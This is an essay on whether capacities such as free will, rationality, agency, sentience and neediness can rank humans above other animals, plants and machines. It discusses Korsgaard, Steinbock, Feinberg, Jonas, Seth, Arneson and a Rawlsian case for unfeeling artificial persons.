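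Even if humans do have this freedom, they may not be the only ones. Helen Steward argued in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that many animals settle for themselves how they will move, and that determinism would make this impossible. It is also unclear why independence from prior causes should raise anyone's rank. On the usual interpretations of quantum physics, nothing settles in advance when a radium atom will decay, but we don't rank radium higher because of this. A defender could reply that the woman, unlike the atom, controls what she does. But her choice seems to be controlled rather than random because she acts for reasons, which brings us to the other side of the dilemma.

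### If free will comes in degrees

People vary in how well they respond to reasons. A four-year-old who has promised not to eat the cake may hold out for ten minutes, and her teenage brother for an afternoon. Their father may keep the same promise when sober and break it after a few drinks. Some animals seem to respond to reasons in a similar way. A dog may leave a sausage on the table while its owner is watching and take it when she goes out. The dog probably isn't responding to a moral reason, which Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility, but it does adjust its behaviour to what it stands to gain or lose. Responding to reasons doesn't obviously require a living body, so a machine might do it too.

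Humans may not be the only animals that care about their desires. In 2007 Theodore Evans and Michael Beran reported an experiment in which sweets piled up in a container for as long as a chimpanzee refrained from taking any. The chimpanzees played with toys more when they could reach the sweets than when they couldn't, as if to distract themselves from the temptation. This doesn't show that they cared which of their desires they acted on, since they might just have learned that playing leads to more sweets. But it suggests that Frankfurt's claim that all other animals are wantons is less obvious than he assumed.

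If having more of these abilities meant a higher rank, the woman would rank below her more level-headed sister. Giving the same rank to everyone who meets a threshold would avoid this, but some chimpanzees might meet it too.

A better defence relies on an ability that a being either has or lacks. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works in Kant's tradition, thinks other animals act on their desires and perceptions but can't ask whether these are good reasons. A pig that hears a loud noise may run away. The woman can notice her fear, ask whether the noise is a reason to run, and decide that it isn't. According to *Fellow Creatures*, a review of Korsgaard's 2018 book of the same name, she thinks rationality and the capacity to evaluate oneself might make an "enormous difference" between us and the other animals.

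This seems to me the most promising way to separate humans from dogs with sausages, even though children acquire the ability gradually. But it would also separate the woman from her newborn baby, and the defender still has to explain why having this ability should make a being matter more.

### Does choosing give things their value?

Kant's followers have an explanation. In her earlier work, Korsgaard found in Kant an argument that rational choice is the source of all other value. Birch reconstructs it roughly as follows:

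1. We can't rationally decide to pursue something unless we take it to be good.
2. We can't take it to be good unless we think that we, as rational agents, give value to things by choosing them.
3. A being that gives value to things by choosing them has fundamental value.
4. We can't claim this value for our own rational agency and deny it to the rational agency of others.

If this is right, a woman who decides to learn the cello has to regard every rational being as fundamentally valuable. This appears to leave out pigs, which don't choose in the relevant sense.

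Birch doubts the first step. He doesn't think he would be any less rational if he ate a cake while believing it was bad to do so. He also notes that the conclusion is conditional, because someone who doesn't value all rational beings could accept the argument and conclude that they must be incapable of rational action in Korsgaard's demanding sense.

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard herself changed the argument to include animals. If our choices made things good, nothing would be good before we chose it, and we would have no basis for choosing. But eating looks good to a hungry woman before she decides to eat, and it is good for her because she is an animal with natural inclinations. Korsgaard concludes that in pursuing such things we value ourselves as beings that feel, and that we can't consistently deny the same value to other beings that feel.

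Birch replies on behalf of a more orthodox Kantian. Food, comfort and freedom from pain also keep us able to reason, so a rational agent could value them solely for that purpose. The agent might not value sex for pleasure in this way, but doesn't have to regard it as good at all, and many people, including Kant, haven't. Korsgaard has shown that we can, and often do, value ourselves as feeling beings, but her argument depends on the claim that we must.

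Birch is probably right that the argument doesn't require anyone to value pigs, but that doesn't support ranking them below us. The original argument gives rational beings a reason to value one another, and that doesn't imply that other beings have less value or none. The orthodox reply is also hard to believe as an account of why pain is bad. It implies that a toothache matters only because it makes thinking difficult, whereas most people with a toothache would first say that it hurts.

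### Extra weight for responsible beings

In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Steinbock (1978) defended giving human interests extra weight without relying on Kant's theory of value. She agreed with Singer that suffering always counts for something. We have a reason not to pull a cat's tail because it hurts the cat, and it is irrelevant that the cat can't make free choices. But she denied that an animal's suffering counts as much as similar suffering in a human.

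Steinbock mentions three capacities that humans have and other animals apparently lack. We hold humans responsible for what they do. Humans can be altruistic, in that recognising another's need can itself motivate them to help. They also want to respect themselves and to carry out their own purposes instead of being the instrument of someone else's will.

She illustrates the first two with a house full of rats that carry disease and bite the children. We can't reason with the rats or persuade them that they are treating us unjustly, so we can only try to get rid of them. This explains why we use traps instead of arguments, but not why a rat's pain should count for less. A toddler who bites other children can't follow the argument either, and nobody thinks his earache matters less because of that.

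The desire for self-respect gives people interests that other animals may lack. Steinbock points out that slavery is an affront to a human's dignity even if the master is kind, which she thinks can't be true of a horse. But someone who gives similar interests equal weight can account for this difference, because the horse has no similar interest to weigh. Steinbock draws the stronger conclusion that these capacities entitle humans to "a privileged position in the moral community", and that we may make animals suffer in experiments if this is the only way to free people from crippling diseases.

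To reach that conclusion, she argues that we can't value human lives more than animal lives without also giving more weight to human suffering. We value human lives more because of what humans can do, and people in severe pain can't do those things. This is plausible for pain that stops someone from thinking or working. But then the human's pain is worse because it takes more away from the person, as McMahan also observed, and we don't need to add weight for the person's status. The argument gives us no reason to think that a brief pain that interrupts nothing matters more in a human than in a rat.

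In Steinbock's better example, she might love her own dog far more than a child she has never met, but if both were starving she would feel obliged to feed the child first. She can't be favouring her own here, because the dog is hers. Still, a child who starves loses far more than a dog does, so someone who believes in equal consideration can also feed the child first. If they instead had equally bad headaches and she had one painkiller that would work for either, her obligation to give it to the child would be less clear.

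She acknowledges that some severely disabled humans have less capacity for responsibility than some chimpanzees. Given her argument, she doubts that anyone will find a morally relevant difference that would justify experimenting on the chimpanzee instead of the human. The thought of experimenting on such a person horrifies her, but she admits that her horror may not be a moral emotion.

In *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, Braus (2025) looks at what beings do with their agency. As a consequentialist, he judges actions and moral rules by their results. He proposes that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to suffer and on how reliably it reduces suffering overall. Honeybees and mosquitoes probably have similar capacities for feeling, but honeybees pollinate the plants that feed countless other animals, while mosquitoes spread disease. Braus thinks that if we had to harm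 one of them, we should spare the bees, and that this gives them a higher status.

Braus then imagines angels, who can suffer as much as humans but would rank above us because they are much better at helping others. If some of them became mentally diseased and began to cause suffering, they would sink below humans and then below all other animals, until their status was negative and we could justifiably imprison or kill them. Braus ranks humans as a species well above other animals because we have an unusually broad instinct for compassion. But we are also freer than other animals to act against our instincts, so he thinks individual humans range from far above other animals to below them, with a violent psychopath ranking below a guide dog.

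Freedom of this kind wouldn't place humans above animals. It would spread them out, and put some of them at the bottom.

Braus counts a being's usefulness to others as part of its status, but moral status is supposed to be how much a being counts for its own sake. In an epidemic, we might vaccinate nurses before accountants because nurses will save more lives. This doesn't mean that a nurse's pain matters more than an accountant's. A guide dog deserves protection partly because of the person it guides, but we look after a white cane for the same reason. We may have to lock up a violent man to protect other people, and his toothache in prison can still count as much as anyone else's. Braus's view would also seem to lower a kind woman's status once illness left her unable to help anyone.

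### Agency as a source of duties

A lion that kills an antelope does nothing wrong, because it can't ask whether it ought to. A woman who shoots an antelope for fun can ask, so she may be doing wrong. In this example, being a moral agent makes the woman answerable for what she does to the antelope, but it doesn't make her interests more important than the antelope's.

Steinbock writes in her account of altruism that we are sometimes moved simply by recognising that someone is in pain, and that "pain is a bad thing, no matter who suffers it". So one capacity that is supposed to make human pain count for more is the ability to see that pain is bad whoever has it. Steinbock could consistently reply that pain might be bad in everyone but worse in some. However, the ability to recognise a reason to help others doesn't seem like something that would make one's own pain worse.

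Another possible reply is that people earn privileges by fulfilling duties. People who keep their promises and refrain from stealing bear a burden for everyone's benefit, and it seems fair that they get something in return. A pig bears no such burden. This may give people who cooperate special claims on one another, such as a claim to a fair share of what they produce together. But it doesn't seem to affect how much suffering matters, since even someone who has never done anything for others can expect a dentist to use an anaesthetic.

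Agency brings moral claims as well as duties. The woman has a right to refuse an operation, and the pig has no comparable right because it can't consider the question. If Feldman is right that domination wrongs someone by overriding her will, the woman's agency also means she can be wronged in a way that a stone can't. These claims protect her control over her own life but don't give her control over the pig's.

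According to the review of *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard holds that human lives are no better than the lives of other animals and don't matter more, however large a difference rationality makes. This follows from her view that things matter only to some creature or other. But someone who rejects that view can still doubt that morality makes us superior. To call humans morally better than pigs, we would have to judge both by moral standards, which don't apply to pigs. Similarly, passing a driving test doesn't make someone a better driver than her cat, which never took the test. Even if we did compare moral records, ours would include every murder and war, and pigs would have no wrongs on theirs.

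As someone who ranks beings by free will might argue, the capacity for morality may be admirable in itself, even in people who misuse it. But we can also admire great mathematicians without thinking that they have a stronger claim to relief from pain.

### Persons who feel nothing

If agency makes someone a person, a being might be a person without feeling anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that John Rawls's account of persons in *Political Liberalism* (1993) allows this. Rawls wanted principles of justice that people could accept despite deep disagreements about religion and philosophy, so he avoided controversial claims about souls or minds. He regarded citizens as free and equal because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form,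 revise and pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what is worth having or doing in life. For Rawls, having both is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of justice.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls distinguished between acting *from* a principle and merely acting in line with it because he was worried about citizens who cooperate only while it suits them. A just society needs people who keep to fair terms even when they could gain by breaking them. A system that felt nothing might do this reliably, so acting from a principle may not require an inner life. We could test whether it does, for example by checking whether it judged a voting rule the same way when it belonged to the majority and when it belonged to the minority.

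The second power seems to require feeling even more, since it is hard to see how anything could be good for a system that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that a person's conception of the good needn't mention feelings. An artist may care only about her work and not about her own happiness, and Rawls would still respect her choice. They argue that in his theory, her claims on society come from her standing as someone who sets her own ends, not from how her life feels. They see no reason to deny the same standing to a system that could set and revise its own ends.

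They don't think that current AI systems have the two powers. They describe language models as good at analysing moral questions but "deeply inconstant" in what they do, and they call the idea that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good over something like a human lifetime "fanciful". They also doubt that the powers will appear by themselves as systems improve, and expect that somebody would have to design a system to have them. If that happened, they see four ways to respond:

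| Response | What it involves | Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | Add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's account. | It would base citizenship on a disputed theory of mind. |
| Reject | Replace Rawls's account with one that takes sides on such disputes and excludes unfeeling systems. | It is coherent, but it gives up political liberalism. |
| Extend | Treat the systems as persons on the same terms as humans. | It ignores how differently they would live. |
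| Rethink | Treat them as persons, but work out afresh what they and humans would owe each other. | They tentatively prefer it. |

They prefer the last option partly because an artificial person might be able to copy itself. If it made a thousand copies before an election, it would be unclear how many votes the copies should have.

A sentientist will object that this misses what matters most, which is whether a system can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that we would wrong a person by treating her only as something that feels pleasure and pain. A sentientist can agree and still think that a being has to feel something before we can wrong it.

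Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also imagine systems that have worked alongside humans and followed the rules, but receive none of the proceeds because they aren't sentient. They argue that these aren't terms of cooperation at all. In another of their examples, an upgrade gives one of these systems the faint feelings of a shrimp. If persons have to be sentient, the upgrade instantly turns something with the moral standing of a chair into a full citizen, which seems disproportionate.

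The second example is less of a problem for sentientists than it looks. They can say that the upgrade matters so much because it creates someone for whom things can go well or badly, and that the system already had everything else a person needs. The unpaid workers example is more troubling, but it may seem so unfair because we imagine the systems minding. If they feel nothing, it is much less clear that anyone has lost out.

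Rawls's neutrality doesn't settle the matter either. If a city has enough electricity for either a hospital ward or an unfeeling citizen's research, but not both, it has to decide how much the citizen's claim counts, which requires some view of whether feeling matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar may have shown that an unfeeling system could be a good partner in a scheme of cooperation, but whether it would matter for its own sake depends on the dispute about consciousness that they hoped to avoid.

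Their view implies a kind of ranking. They hold that we owe more to persons than to merely sentient beings, so an unfeeling system with both moral powers would have a standing that a pig lacks. Rawls thought we owe animals compassion but not justice. Even so, the system's higher standing wouldn't entitle it to ignore the pig's pain. It could understand why it shouldn't hurt the pig, and we could hold it responsible if it did.

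## Does it matter whether a being feels its needs?

The unfeeling citizen that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagined would need electricity but would never mind running out of it. People have drawn opposite conclusions about need. Some think a thing that feels no needs has no claims of its own, so anyone may use it as a tool. Others think neediness is a weakness, so a being that depends on others is inferior to one that can look after itself. Someone who accepted both views would have to rank a stone lowest because it feels no needs, and God highest because God has no needs.

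People have nevertheless used both ideas, that a group feels too little and that it needs too much, against the same victims. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, claimed to have discovered a disease that made black people's skin insensitive to pain. He said it was most common among those who had no white master to look after them, and he recommended forced labour as a cure.

### Four needs in one house

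Suppose a woman comes home from work. Her dog is thirsty, her fern is drying out, and her robot vacuum cleaner is low on charge. She has a vitamin B12 deficiency that she hasn't noticed but could eventually damage her nerves.

Only the dog feels his need, assuming that ferns and vacuum cleaners feel nothing. The woman is unaware of her deficiency, but it matters no less for that. If her doctor sees it in a blood test, he owes it to her to tell her. The vacuum cleaner detects its need by measuring its battery, and then drives back to its dock. If detecting a need gave something a claim to have it met, the vacuum cleaner would have a better claim than the woman.

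So a need can matter even if the being that has it doesn't feel it. It is harder to say whether needs matter in something that can't feel any of them. Feinberg (1974) argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that they don't, at least not for that thing's own sake. He pointed out that "need" has two senses. In one, a thing needs whatever it takes to reach a goal or perform a function, as the vacuum cleaner needs charge. In the other, a being needs something because going without would harm it. If a man's car needs washing, we may reproach the man, but if a child needs a good meal, we are concerned for the child.

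Feinberg thought that only beings with interests can have rights, or needs in the second sense. He argued that rights require interests because a right is supposed to benefit its holder, and anyone who speaks for the holder has to represent its interests. He also thought that interests consist of desires and aims, which require at least a rudimentary kind of belief. The dog wants the water in the bowl because he has some dim expectation about what drinking it will do. The fern expects nothing, so it has no desires and therefore no interests.

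The woman doesn't want vitamin B12 in particular, but she does want to stay healthy, so Feinberg can count her need. He denied that people have to know about a harm to suffer it. Someone who spreads lies about her in a distant town harms her even if she never finds out.

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), the American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster replied that being alive is enough to qualify for moral concern. Plants maintain and heal themselves, so he found it hard to deny that they have an interest in staying alive. He saw nothing absurd in speaking up for a tree's need for sun and water when a developer wants to pave around it. He also suggested that feeling evolved because it helps animals avoid threats to their lives, which would make it a means to something more important.

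Paul Taylor developed a similar view in *Respect for Nature* (1986). According to the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he thought that every organism pursues a good of its own, whether or not it is aware of doing so. A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree, even though the tree feels no pain. Taylor didn't extend this to machines, because a car's need for oil is really its owner's need.

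| Who or what has the need | What would meet it | To whom we might owe this, on Feinberg's view | To whom we might owe this, on Taylor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty dog | Water | The dog | The dog |
| Woman with an unnoticed deficiency | Diagnosis and treatment | The woman | The woman |
| Drying fern | Water | People with an interest in the fern | The fern |
| Vacuum cleaner low on charge | Charging | Its owner | Its owner |

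They disagree only about the fern. Feinberg argued that plants' functions come from human interests. When a gardener pinches off dead flowers before they can seed, the bush flowers again and we say it is flourishing, although she has frustrated its natural tendency. Feinberg concluded that what flourishes is our interest in the bush. But she can frustrate the bush's tendency only if it has one, and ferns grew for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed to give them a function. Feinberg himself explained a rock's lack of interests partly by its lack of "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments", and a fern has all of these.

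So Taylor seems right that things can go well or badly for a fern in some sense, but it doesn't follow that we owe the fern anything. Schmidtz observes in *Are All Species Equal?* (1998) that plants can't care what happens to them. He still thinks it would be wrong to chop down a tree for fun, because people who do this fail to respect their own values and themselves. This seems to me a better explanation than our owing the tree something, though it won't persuade anyone who denies that interests require a point of view.

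Even if Feinberg is right, people are not free to do whatever they like with things that feel nothing. If the woman's neighbour took her vacuum cleaner apart, he would wrong her, though not the vacuum cleaner.

### Which needs come first

The British philosopher David Wiggins gave an influential account of why some needs have moral force. In *Claims of Need* (1985) he argued that, in the morally important sense, we need what we must have to avoid serious harm. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that it would be bizarre to ask this about a baby who needs a clean nappy. On Wiggins's view, the word "need" in the baby's case already includes the purpose of avoiding harm.

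*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) explains the "must" in terms of possible futures. Roughly, the woman needs treatment if she gets it in every realistically possible future in which she escapes harm. Colton thinks this is too strict. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt needs warm clothes, but a large campfire or a dune buggy might save him too. For each of these, there is a possible future in which he survives without it, so Wiggins's test implies that he doesn't need any of them in particular, only something that will keep him warm or take him to safety.

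Colton proposes that we compare how someone's life would go with the thing they need and without it. The stranded man needs warm clothes because, as things stand, his life would go worse without them, leaving him further below a satisfactory level. Colton adds that we can need protection from a danger that might never harm us, which is why people need seat belts even on journeys that end safely.

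We can't tell from either account whether to water the fern for its own sake. Colton's is about people, and Wiggins's depends on what we count as harm, and Feinberg and Taylor disagree about that.

Wiggins also distinguished how bad a harm would be from how urgently someone has to prevent it. The dog's need for water and the woman's need for vitamin B12 are both entrenched, meaning that neither being can easily change so as to do without the thing, and neither water nor B12 has a good substitute. Her deficiency might do more lasting damage than a few more hours of thirst would do to the dog, but his need is more urgent tonight, so she should fill his bowl before she rings the surgery in the morning.

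This puts the dog's claim first without placing the dog above the woman. Once the dog has drunk, her treatment becomes the more pressing need, though neither's status has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes needs people have in general, such as the need for sleep, from needs they have now because they lack something. Only the second kind gives others a reason to step in. Such needs come and go during the day, whereas a being's rank is supposed to depend on what kind of being it is.

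A defender of the hierarchy view could accept all this and still give extra weight to the woman's needs. If she and the dog were both dying of thirst and there was water for only one, their needs would be equally urgent, so we would have to consider how much each would lose by dying, and perhaps their status. But the defender would need a separate argument that the woman has higher status, because the fact that both need water doesn't show that she does.

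### Why living things have needs

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas traced both need and freedom to metabolism, the process by which an organism exchanges matter with its surroundings. A dog goes on existing by replacing his matter, while a stone keeps the matter it has. EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas* describes an organism's material parts as only its "temporary contents". The dog is therefore free of any particular bit of matter in a way that the stone isn't, but he has to keep taking in new matter to stay alive, so he has needs and the stone doesn't. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom".

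Jonas also offered an explanation of why animals feel their needs. A plant usually takes in water and minerals where it stands, while an animal often has to find food some way off. Jonas thought that desire keeps the animal going until it eats, and that fear does something similar when a threat is still at a distance.

Critics object to calling a mere organism free, and Marcos (2023) discusses this objection, along with Jonas's neglect of reproduction, in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*. A candle flame keeps its shape while wax and air pass through it, and nobody calls it free. Jonas could reply that a flame doesn't repair itself or make its own wick. This is a good reply, but it means that freedom requires self-maintenance as well as exchanging matter. Jonas's freedom is also much less than free will, since a fern has some of it and we don't hold ferns responsible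 for anything.

A second objection is that Jonas projected human inner life onto metabolism. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, he suggested that an organism that responds to a stimulus also feels itself in doing so. If that were true of all organisms, the fern might have felt needs after all. According to *Encounter and Otherness*, the objection is partly misguided but does reveal ambiguities in how Jonas understood our encounters with other beings. Watching a fern turn towards the light doesn't show us whether the fern feels anything.

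Jonas's theory explains why organisms need things more convincingly than it shows what they feel. It also casts doubt on the idea that a freer being must need less. A dog can go places a fern can't, but it needs exercise and company as well as water.

### Could a machine feel a need?

Some recent work makes feeling depend on the kind of self-maintenance that interested Jonas. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. In his view, the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep things like temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. He thinks emotions and moods are how we experience this regulation.

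If Seth is right, the vacuum cleaner's battery reading is less like thirst than it seems. Thirst is part of how the dog's body keeps itself alive, and a dog that has died of thirst can't be revived with water. The vacuum cleaner doesn't have to recharge to go on existing. If its battery goes flat, its owner can plug it in next week and it will work as before.

Several replies accept the importance of biology but question how Seth uses it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks it is probably a mistake to use prediction to explain much more than perception. If so, the connection between life and feeling needs a different explanation. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, which would leave open whether engineers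 could build a machine with them. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, arguing that because of hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, we are very unlikely to be able to set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, the kind of conscious AI that Seth considers possible would be "in some relevant sense alive". In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that would have to keep themselves within safe limits. They thought this might give machines something like feelings. Seth's argument wouldn't rule out consciousness in such a robot as easily as it does in a program on an ordinary computer, which could ask for help persuasively without needing anything for itself.

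A robot could, like the fern, maintain itself and feel nothing. Taylor would then have trouble explaining why the fern has a good of its own and the robot doesn't. He could say that the robot's goals come from its makers, but this is less convincing if the robot repairs itself and keeps running long after they have died.

### Need as a mark of inferiority

The idea that dependence lowers a being has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Adam Smith, who said in his lectures of the 1760s that nothing corrupts and debases the mind as much as dependency. It also quotes Ralph Waldo Emerson, who in 1841 begrudged every cent he gave to poor people he had no connection to.

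Smith thought that dependence makes people servile and that commerce helps to free them. If a servant flatters her employer because he can dismiss her whenever he likes, that is a reason to limit his power over her, not evidence that she was a lesser being to begin with. Smith also thought that everyone needs other people. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he observed that even a labourer's woollen coat takes the work of a great many people.

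Self-sufficiency is also a poor guide to rank. Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that someone who doesn't need a city must be a beast or a god. A solitary snake needs less company than a woman does, and a stone needs nothing.

Val Plumwood argued in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993) that those who dominate others tend to deny how much they depend on them. They rely on other people's work but treat it as mere background to what they do themselves, a habit she called "backgrounding". For example, a Greek master who left his household to a steward and spent his time on philosophy might have thought of the steward as the dependent one, though without the steward he would have had to manage the household himself. Plumwood applied the same idea to nature, which people use constantly but notice mainly when something goes wrong.

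Her argument works against anyone who claims that they need us and we don't need them, but it doesn't show that the two sides have equal status. We depend on oxygen, for example, and don't owe it anything. Similarly, a farmer can admit that he couldn't make a living without his pigs and still think they rank below him. But he can no longer base that ranking on the claim that the pigs are dependent and he isn't.

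The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha had severe cognitive disabilities and needed lifelong care, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependency is a normal part of human life and made it central to her account of justice. Everyone starts out as a helpless infant, and most people are later helpless again through illness, injury or old age. Kittay criticised theories of justice that begin with independent adults who cooperate throughout their lives, because such theories leave out people who need care and those who provide it. Someone who looks after a child all day can't easily earn a living, so she comes to depend on others too.

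If dependence lowered someone's status, a surgeon would lose status by having a stroke and regain it as she learned to walk and wash herself again. Her children might lose status too if they gave up work to look after her. A defender of self-sufficiency could say that only lifelong dependence counts, but this would rank Sesha below everyone else because of the needs that gave others a reason to care for her.

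Kittay accepted that a carer has more power than the person she cares for, and thought this could be just if the carer didn't abuse that power. Dependence often makes people easier to dominate, which is a reason to give them more protection.

### Ranking by vulnerability

French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, proposed that greater need should give a being higher priority. He argued that a ranking of species can express moral priorities, based on the range of ways different beings are vulnerable, without making arrogant claims about human superiority. A being with more complex capacities has more kinds of needs and interests, so more can go wrong for it. Valadez's argument for levels of moral status is similar.

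French thought that people who call all species equal contradict themselves when they let vital human needs override the needs of other species. Schmidtz disagrees, arguing that a soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life needn't regard the enemy as an inferior form of life, and the same is true of someone who kills a bear in self-defence.

Schmidtz agrees with French that species aren't equal, but he objects to ranking them by vulnerability. If being more vulnerable means having more to lose, a millionaire is more vulnerable than a pauper. If it means being more likely to lose something, the ranking would change every day, and an amphibian species would often be at the top.

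Wiggins's account suggests that we could deal with the millionaire by measuring vulnerability by how easily someone could suffer serious harm. If the millionaire lost half his fortune, he would lose far more money than the pauper has but still have everything he needs, while the pauper might go hungry after losing ten pounds. This measure gives the right answer about the pauper, but it makes the ranking depend on circumstances again. The pauper would drop below the millionaire if she won the lottery and he went bankrupt.

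Schmidtz also argues that vulnerability can't be what fundamentally matters. If having complex capacities isn't morally important, he says, being in danger of losing them isn't either, so the ranking must already rest on the capacities themselves. This objection is good when the harm is the loss of a capacity, as when someone goes blind, but weaker when the harm comes from having one. A woman who can imagine next week can dread an operation for days, and her dread is bad for her whether or not we admire the ability to imagine the future.

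French could therefore still claim that complex beings are open to more kinds of harm, and that we should take more precautions on their behalf. But as with Valadez's levels, this doesn't give them priority when the harm is the same.

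## Can a capacity rank kinds of being without also ranking people?

Capacities vary within species as well as between them. A newborn baby reasons no better than a pig, and some adults reason much better than others. So anyone who thinks the ability to reason ranks humans above pigs has to explain why the baby outranks the pig too, and why the best reasoners don't outrank everyone else. Arneson takes both difficulties from Singer in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999) and finds the one about adults more troubling.

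### Where humans and other animals overlap

The difficulty about the baby leads to the species-overlap argument, which many philosophers call the argument from marginal cases:

1. If a capacity is basic enough for every human to have it, some other animals have it too.
2. If a capacity is so demanding that no other animal has it, some humans lack it too.
3. So no capacity belongs to all humans and to no other animals.
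4. A being's moral status depends on its own capacities.
5. So whichever capacity gives a higher status, either some other animals have that status or some humans don't.

Babies can feel pain, for example, but so can pigs. Pigs can't follow a moral argument, but babies can't either.

The argument shows that, given steps 1 and 2, we can't consistently believe both that a being's own capacities determine its status and that all humans, but no other animals, have the higher status. We could remove the inconsistency by raising some animals to the status of humans, by accepting that some humans have a lower status, or by basing status on something other than capacities. The argument doesn't support any one of these options over the others. Singer uses it on behalf of animals, but someone callous enough could accept every step and conclude that babies matter less than we thought.

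Some of Singer's opponents dispute his facts. Francis and Norman (1978), in *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others*, accuse him of exaggerating the overlap between human and animal abilities. They point out that an ordinary three-year-old talks and reasons far better than any other primate, and that most people with Down's syndrome can use language to think about the future and make plans. They admit that newborn babies have very limited minds, and that infants with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain, have few or no intellectual capacities. But they note that people already disagree about what we owe such infants.

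This is a fair correction, because careless versions of the argument treat all disabled people as alike. But even a small overlap creates the inconsistency. The hardest cases for anyone who bases status on reasoning are conscious people, such as Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha, whose disabilities are much more severe than those of most people with Down's syndrome but who are nothing like infants with anencephaly.

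Someone might object that we have no fair way to compare a baby's intelligence with a horse's. Arneson answers that if we can't compare human minds with animal minds, we can say that ours are different but not that they are superior.

### Differences among people

Suppose we could score everyone's ability to reason and govern themselves from 0 to 100, and that full moral status requires a score of 30. Two people score 40 and 95, and a chimpanzee scores 29. The two people have the same status, and the chimpanzee has a much lower one. Yet the person with 40 is only 11 points above the chimpanzee and 55 below the other person. If the single point between 29 and 30 matters so much, it is hard to see why the 55 points between the two people should make no difference to their status.

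Arneson compares this to a society that thinks being tall is better than being short and makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. Its rules are consistent, but someone seven feet tall could reasonably ask why he doesn't rank above someone who only just qualifies.

### Accepting that people are unequal

Some philosophers accept that humans don't all have the same status. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argued that the status of humans with the most severe cognitive impairments is closer to that of animals with similar capacities than most people believe, and that we should treat those animals much better than we do. But he still held that everyone above a certain threshold of capacity has equal status.

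If a score of 20 gives someone a lower status than a score of 40, it is hard to explain why 40 doesn't give someone a lower status than 95. McMahan returned to this problem in *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008). He found it almost unthinkable to give up our belief in equality, but he doubted that the belief had a secure basis.

Another possibility, which Arneson considers, is to accept unequal status in principle but treat people as equals in practice. The relevant abilities are complicated, we measure them badly, and prejudice distorts our judgement, so a government that tried to sort its citizens by their capacity for reason would make terrible mistakes. The history of slavery supports this argument. But Arneson doubts that this is all most people mean by equality. He thinks his own right to live as he chooses counts for as much as anyone else's, even though nobody disputes that many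 people are more intelligent than he is. And we protect people with advanced dementia, although there is often little doubt about how much they have lost.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point. If we treat a disabled baby as having full moral status only because doing otherwise might endanger other people, we aren't doing it for the baby's own sake. That reason therefore doesn't show that the baby has full moral status.

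### One status for everyone above a line

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls suggested that equality rests on a range property, which everyone above a threshold has equally, however far above it they are. Similarly, all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre than others. For Rawls, the property was having at least a minimum of the two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good.

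But this shows only that we can describe the three people in a way that makes them equal. Arneson objects that Rawls gives no plausible reason to ignore differences above the minimum. People vary in how committed they are to being fair and in how well they can work out what is fair, which are the abilities Rawls considered important. Arneson also notes that Rawls never tried to say where the minimum is.

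A Kantian might avoid ranking people by choosing a capacity that a being either has or lacks, such as the capacity to set itself a goal. Arneson imagines a creature with so little brainpower that it sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and at least one of those goals is to have lunch now. It has the capacity, but hardly anyone would call it our equal. The relevant capacity seems to be the ability to choose sensible goals after weighing complicated reasons, which people have to different degrees.

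Arneson's objection to Frankfurt is similar. Suppose two kinds of deer are alike except that one, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its desire to graze and wants the desire to stop. These deer care for a moment about which of their desires they act on, which is Frankfurt's mark of a person, but it would be strange to give them a higher status than the others. It seems that capacities without degrees are usually too trivial to support a large difference in status, and that those important enough to support one vary in degree. He suspects that even the ability to try to do the right thing varies from person to person.

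### Agreeing not to look

In his 2011 article *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, the British philosopher Ian Carter argued that once someone has the minimum capacity to run her own life, respecting her requires us not to examine how much more of it she has. A polling clerk treats voters somewhat like this. He checks that a woman is on the register, but he doesn't ask her to explain the tax system. Carter's requirement can't apply to every relationship, since a piano teacher has to find out how well her pupils play, but it seems right for officials who have power over citizens.

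Carter has a good answer to the objection that refusing to look at a difference doesn't remove it, just as leaving two envelopes sealed doesn't make the amounts of money inside them equal. Moral status consists of reasons to treat a being in certain ways, so if we owe everyone above the minimum the same refusal to look, they are equal in at least that respect.

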